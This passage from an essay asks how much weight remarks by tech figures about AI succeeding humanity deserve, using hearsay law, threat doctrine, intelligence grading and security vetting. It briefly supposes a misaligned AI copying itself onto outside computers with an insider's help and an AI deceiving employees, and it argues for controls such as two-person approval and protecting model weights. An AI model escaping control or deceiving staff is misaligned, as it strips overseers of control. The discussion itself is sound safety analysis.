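In American federal courts, hearsay is a statement made out of court that a lawyer offers as proof that what it asserts is true. Justia's *Rule 801* (2010) reproduces this definition with the drafting committee's notes. Another of the committee's notes, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), lists perception, memory and narration as the things to consider in judging a witness. All three are in doubt in the story of Larry Page's argument with Elon Musk, because Page was whispering outdoors and Musk testified some eleven years later, while suing a competitor.

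However, a person's own words do not count as hearsay when an opponent uses them against him in a lawsuit. If Page were a party to a case in which his views on AI mattered, Musk and Max Tegmark could both testify about what they heard him say, and the jury would decide whether to believe them. Tegmark's book could not normally replace his testimony, because lawyers can't cross-examine a book. The same goes for the many articles that retell the story, so a court would hear two or three witnesses and see very little of what the public has read.

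A person can also adopt somebody else's statement by showing that he believes it. Garry Tan came fairly close to doing so when he put "e/acc" in his profile, though it is unclear which of the movement's statements he was adopting. The guests who applauded Daniel Faggella in New York did not adopt everything in his talk. Silence can also count as adoption, on the theory that a person would protest if someone made a false statement in his presence. The drafting committee considered this inference "a fairly weak one" in criminal cases, since a suspect may be following a lawyer's advice. The inference would be weaker still for Page, because no account describes anyone raising the remark about extinction with him in person.

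The law on threats deals with alarming words that the speaker may not have meant. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some telling her to die, and Colorado convicted him without having to prove that he knew how they would sound. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court majority that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence.

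A successionist remark would not normally count as a "true threat", which must convey that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. That excludes jokes and exaggerations such as "I am going to kill you for showing up late". When a researcher told Vox's reporter that he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, his remark was closer to advocacy than to announcing a plan. The government may punish advocacy only if the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. These limits apply only to the government, so a private company can still dismiss someone over a remark.

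Still, the test is useful outside court because it separates what the words conveyed from what the speaker realised they might convey. A guest who tells a room of strangers that humanity should make way for machines probably knows that he may frighten someone. People can reasonably blame him for that without concluding that he meant what he said.

Intelligence services can grade secondhand accounts with the Admiralty Code, which dates from the 1940s. An analyst grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if its reliability can't be judged, and separately grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if its truth can't be judged. Musk was present but has an interest in the story, so he might get a C, for fairly reliable. His claim that Page called him a speciesist would be a C1, since Tegmark heard it too. His claim about extinction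 might be a C3 or a C4, because no other witness confirms it and it fits badly with Page's praise for Musk's plan to "back up humanity" on Mars.

People find it hard to keep the grade for the source separate from the grade for the information. In older research, most of the pairs that analysts assigned matched, as in A1, B2 or C3. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of grades to 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people. When the analysts judged how trustworthy the information was, the source's grade influenced them more than the information's own grade. Newspaper readers may likewise believe a doubtful sentence because a well-placed person reported it. The code also covers only whether the remark was made, so even a C1 doesn't show what Page meant.

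Officials who vet people for secret work treat remarks with the most suspicion. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which set the criteria for American security clearances, acknowledge that there is "no positive test for allegiance" and list warning signs instead. These include advocating sabotage or treason, sympathising with people who attempt it, and putting another country's interests above those of the United States. If "humanity" replaced "the United States", a firm preference for succession could count as a warning sign by itself. The guidelines also tell officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. In the illustrative calculation, an official who applied that rule to every successionist remark would turn away 50 collaborators and 4,995 other people.

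But the guidelines also require officials to consider the whole person, including debts, drinking, criminal record and honesty. This fits Kathleen Herbig's finding that many American spies acted mainly for money. Brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest counts in an applicant's favour, which would help a student who went to one of Faggella's symposia more than someone who had argued for succession for years. Officials can also grant a clearance with a warning, or with measures to manage a specific risk.

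US security vetting also takes into account how much harm a person could do in the post he would hold. A "sensitive position" is one whose occupant could seriously damage national security, even without seeing any secrets. Yet the President, members of Congress and federal judges are exempt from vetting, partly because voters or senators have already judged them. Founders of AI companies may have comparable power over a dangerous system, but no voter or senator has approved them.

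### The costs of being wrong

In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission spent four weeks examining the background, actions and associations of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The charges included his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although the government had asked for his advice on it. Only one of the three panel members, the chemist Ward Evans, voted to clear him. Evans thought that failing to do so would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". The commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, which ended his formal work for the government. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), issued 55 years after his death, acknowledges that the process violated the commission's own regulations and that evidence of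 bias has emerged since.

Despite his case, political sympathies can still be useful evidence. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who also worked on the bomb project, had been active in the Communist Party as a graduate student, and later accounts identify him as a Soviet agent who passed on nuclear information. His sympathies gave officials more reason to look at him, but treating such sympathies as proof would have harmed many loyal scientists.

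Wrong suspicion also harms people whom nobody accuses. In the Counterman case, the Supreme Court gave three reasons why people hold back lawful speech: they may not know what the law forbids, they may fear that a court will get it wrong, and they may not be able to afford a lawyer. For much the same reasons, an AI researcher might avoid discussing whether machines could one day have interests that matter. That would be a loss, because the question is serious and people who want humans to stay in charge also need an answer to it.

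Punishing people for such remarks can also make the remarks less useful as evidence. A mild penalty mainly deters people who were joking, but a heavy one also deters sincere believers, and someone who intended to help a misaligned AI would have the strongest reason to say nothing. The people still speaking openly would then mostly be philosophers stating their real views.

Wrongly dismissing a remark does more harm when the speaker has more power. Suppose restricting an innocent person does one unit of harm and leaving a collaborator unrestricted does 100. If the restriction works, it is worth imposing once the chance that the person is a collaborator passes 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. That is almost exactly the chance the illustrative calculation gives for a remark heard directly. If the collaborator were a junior employee who could do only 10 units of harm, the chance would have to pass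 about 9 per cent, and a remark would not be enough.

If the collaborator could do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent, the same as the starting figure of one in 1,000. The precaution would then be worth taking with everyone in that position, before anyone had said anything. So when the possible harm is very large, by this calculation it is better to apply controls to everybody than to pay closer attention to what people say.

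### Face value, conduct or access

Torres thinks people should take successionists at their word and call the view "pro-extinctionism". This is partly because some successionists are very powerful, and partly because their reassurances may not mean much when some of them count any posthuman descendants as "humanity". Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who minds only final extinction can sincerely promise to oppose human extinction while being content for successors to replace everybody. Torres also quotes Jaron Lanier, who told Vox that some people in AI think it unethical to have human babies, because a baby would attach them to the biological world. If those people live by this, it would be hard to call their view a pose.

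The distinction between terminal and final extinction shows why "do you want humanity to survive?" is a poor question. Taking remarks at face value also works well for anyone who wants to refute successionism, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who believes it. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres also quotes, argues that we should "engineer our extinction" once resources would do more good if spent on artificial creatures. That argument deserves an answer whatever he would do in practice.

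Relying on a single remark works much less well for judging people. Torres lists Eliezer Yudkowsky with Page and Faggella because he has said that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. Yudkowsky is best known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone and that nobody should build it, so an observer who went by that one remark would suspect one of the technology's most determined opponents.

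One reason to wait for conduct is that it is much better evidence than a remark. In the illustrative calculation, switching off the monitoring raised the chance of collaboration to 17 per cent, while a remark raised it to 1 per cent. Most people with extreme opinions never act on them, and opinions about the future of intelligence are the kind of speech that a free society should protect most. No prominent writer seems to have defended this position about successionists. The closest are Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, who advised police to consider whether someone poses a threat, not only whether he has made one.

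Justice Sonia Sotomayor took a related position on punishing threats in the Counterman case. In a separate opinion, which Justice Neil Gorsuch joined in part, she objected to making recklessness enough for every prosecution over a threat. She thought that threatening someone is an intentional act, so the speaker should have to want his words to sound threatening or be practically certain that they will. But she agreed that recklessness was enough for Counterman, because Colorado had charged him with stalking for repeatedly messaging a woman who kept blocking him. She would also let the state punish a single deliberate threat without waiting for the speaker to act on it.

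Waiting for more evidence is risky when the act could cause a catastrophe. Someone who gives a misaligned AI the means to copy itself onto outside computers may need to do it only once, and an executive's help might look like an ordinary business decision until long afterwards.

A company that protects against everyone with access doesn't have to judge anyone's sincerity. It can require two people to approve any change to an AI system's restrictions, keep records that no single employee can alter, and prevent anyone acting alone from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These measures work against silent collaborators, people who need money, and people whom an AI has deceived, as a Chinese agent's contact deceived Gregg Bergersen. They also catch honest mistakes, and the company doesn't have to accuse anyone.

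Among those who have commented on successionist remarks, David Krueger comes closest to holding this position. He takes the remarks seriously, but his remedy would work the same way if nobody had made them. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he told Canadian MPs that the race to build AI could not continue at anything like its present pace if nobody in the world could get the huge quantities of chips and energy it needs. His proposal would restrain both the successionists and the companies' leaders, who he thinks are truly frightened of what they are building but mistakenly believe that nobody can stop the race.

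Universal controls depend on the people who run them. A founder who can fire the security team can also drop the rule that two people must approve a change. The Security Executive Agent warns that no amount of oversight can replace "the self-discipline and integrity of an individual" in a position of trust. Controls also take time and money, which companies in a race are reluctant to spend. For most employees, universal controls are still the best protection, because they cover the half of collaborators in the calculation who never say anything. For the few people who could remove the controls, both remarks and past actions matter, and outsiders such as regulators are better placed to check these than their own staff.

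### Matching the response to the evidence

An observer can respond to a remark in ways that fall between ignoring it and treating the speaker as an enemy. Asking a question takes little effort, so even a small chance that the answer will matter justifies it. Taking away someone's job or access can ruin a career, so it requires much more evidence.

| Evidence | Response | Cost if the person is innocent |
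|---|---|---|
| A secondhand account, or a fragment of a quotation | Quote the exact words, with their context and the name of whoever reported them | None |
| The person's own words, expressing acceptance or preference | Ask what they would do in particular cases | An awkward conversation |
| A considered view held by someone with power over advanced AI, or a wish to remove a particular safeguard | Examine the decisions they have made | Time and some privacy |
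| Secret or unauthorised help to an AI system, or a stated intention to give it | Restrict access, then investigate and hear their side | Lost work, and possibly a career |

A remark by someone in a higher position justifies more questions and closer examination, but it still isn't proof. A public accusation of collaboration should wait until an investigation has found something, because a false accusation does great harm, and restricting the person's access would usually prevent any damage they could do without an accusation.

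Peter Thiel's answer only needs to be quoted accurately. He hesitated and then said "Yes", and a fair report includes both. Torres, one of his harshest critics, concedes that Thiel does not seem to favour replacing people with separate AIs. In the same interview, Thiel also told Ross Douthat that he would rather keep his body than be uploaded as "just a computer program that simulates me". It would be interesting to hear whether he thinks people who refuse the transformations he favours should be able to stay as they are, but his pause gives no special reason to ask.

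Guillaume Verdon belongs a step higher, because he himself said that e/acc has no allegiance to "the biological substrate". He was expressing at most acceptance of AI succeeding humanity, so the right response is to ask him whether he would choose speed or human survival if the two conflicted. His company makes computers, so he has less direct control over advanced AI systems than the head of a big laboratory. If he chose speed, and his company began supplying such a laboratory, there would be a reason to look at the terms of the supply deal.

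Page's insult and his defence of digital life are well supported, though secondhand, so it is reasonable to ask him what he meant and whether his hopes depended on people surviving. The sentence about extinction needs the most careful quotation, naming Musk as the source and mentioning the lawsuit. If Page confirmed it, his influence at Google would justify examining how he had used that influence on questions of AI safety. Unless he does, a disputed sentence from about 2015 doesn't justify any examination.

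Richard Sutton's words are the best documented of the four, and he very probably means them. That puts him at the top of the second level, where an interviewer should ask him what he would do if his own system imposed itself on people, which Patel did not ask. Until 2026 his influence came mostly from research and lectures, but he now runs Oak Lab, so his opposition to limits on AI could affect how a company handles its systems. If Oak Lab builds a powerful system, regulators should examine its safeguards as they would any other laboratory's, and his views are a reason to do so promptly. Nothing he is known to have said or done would justify restricting his access.
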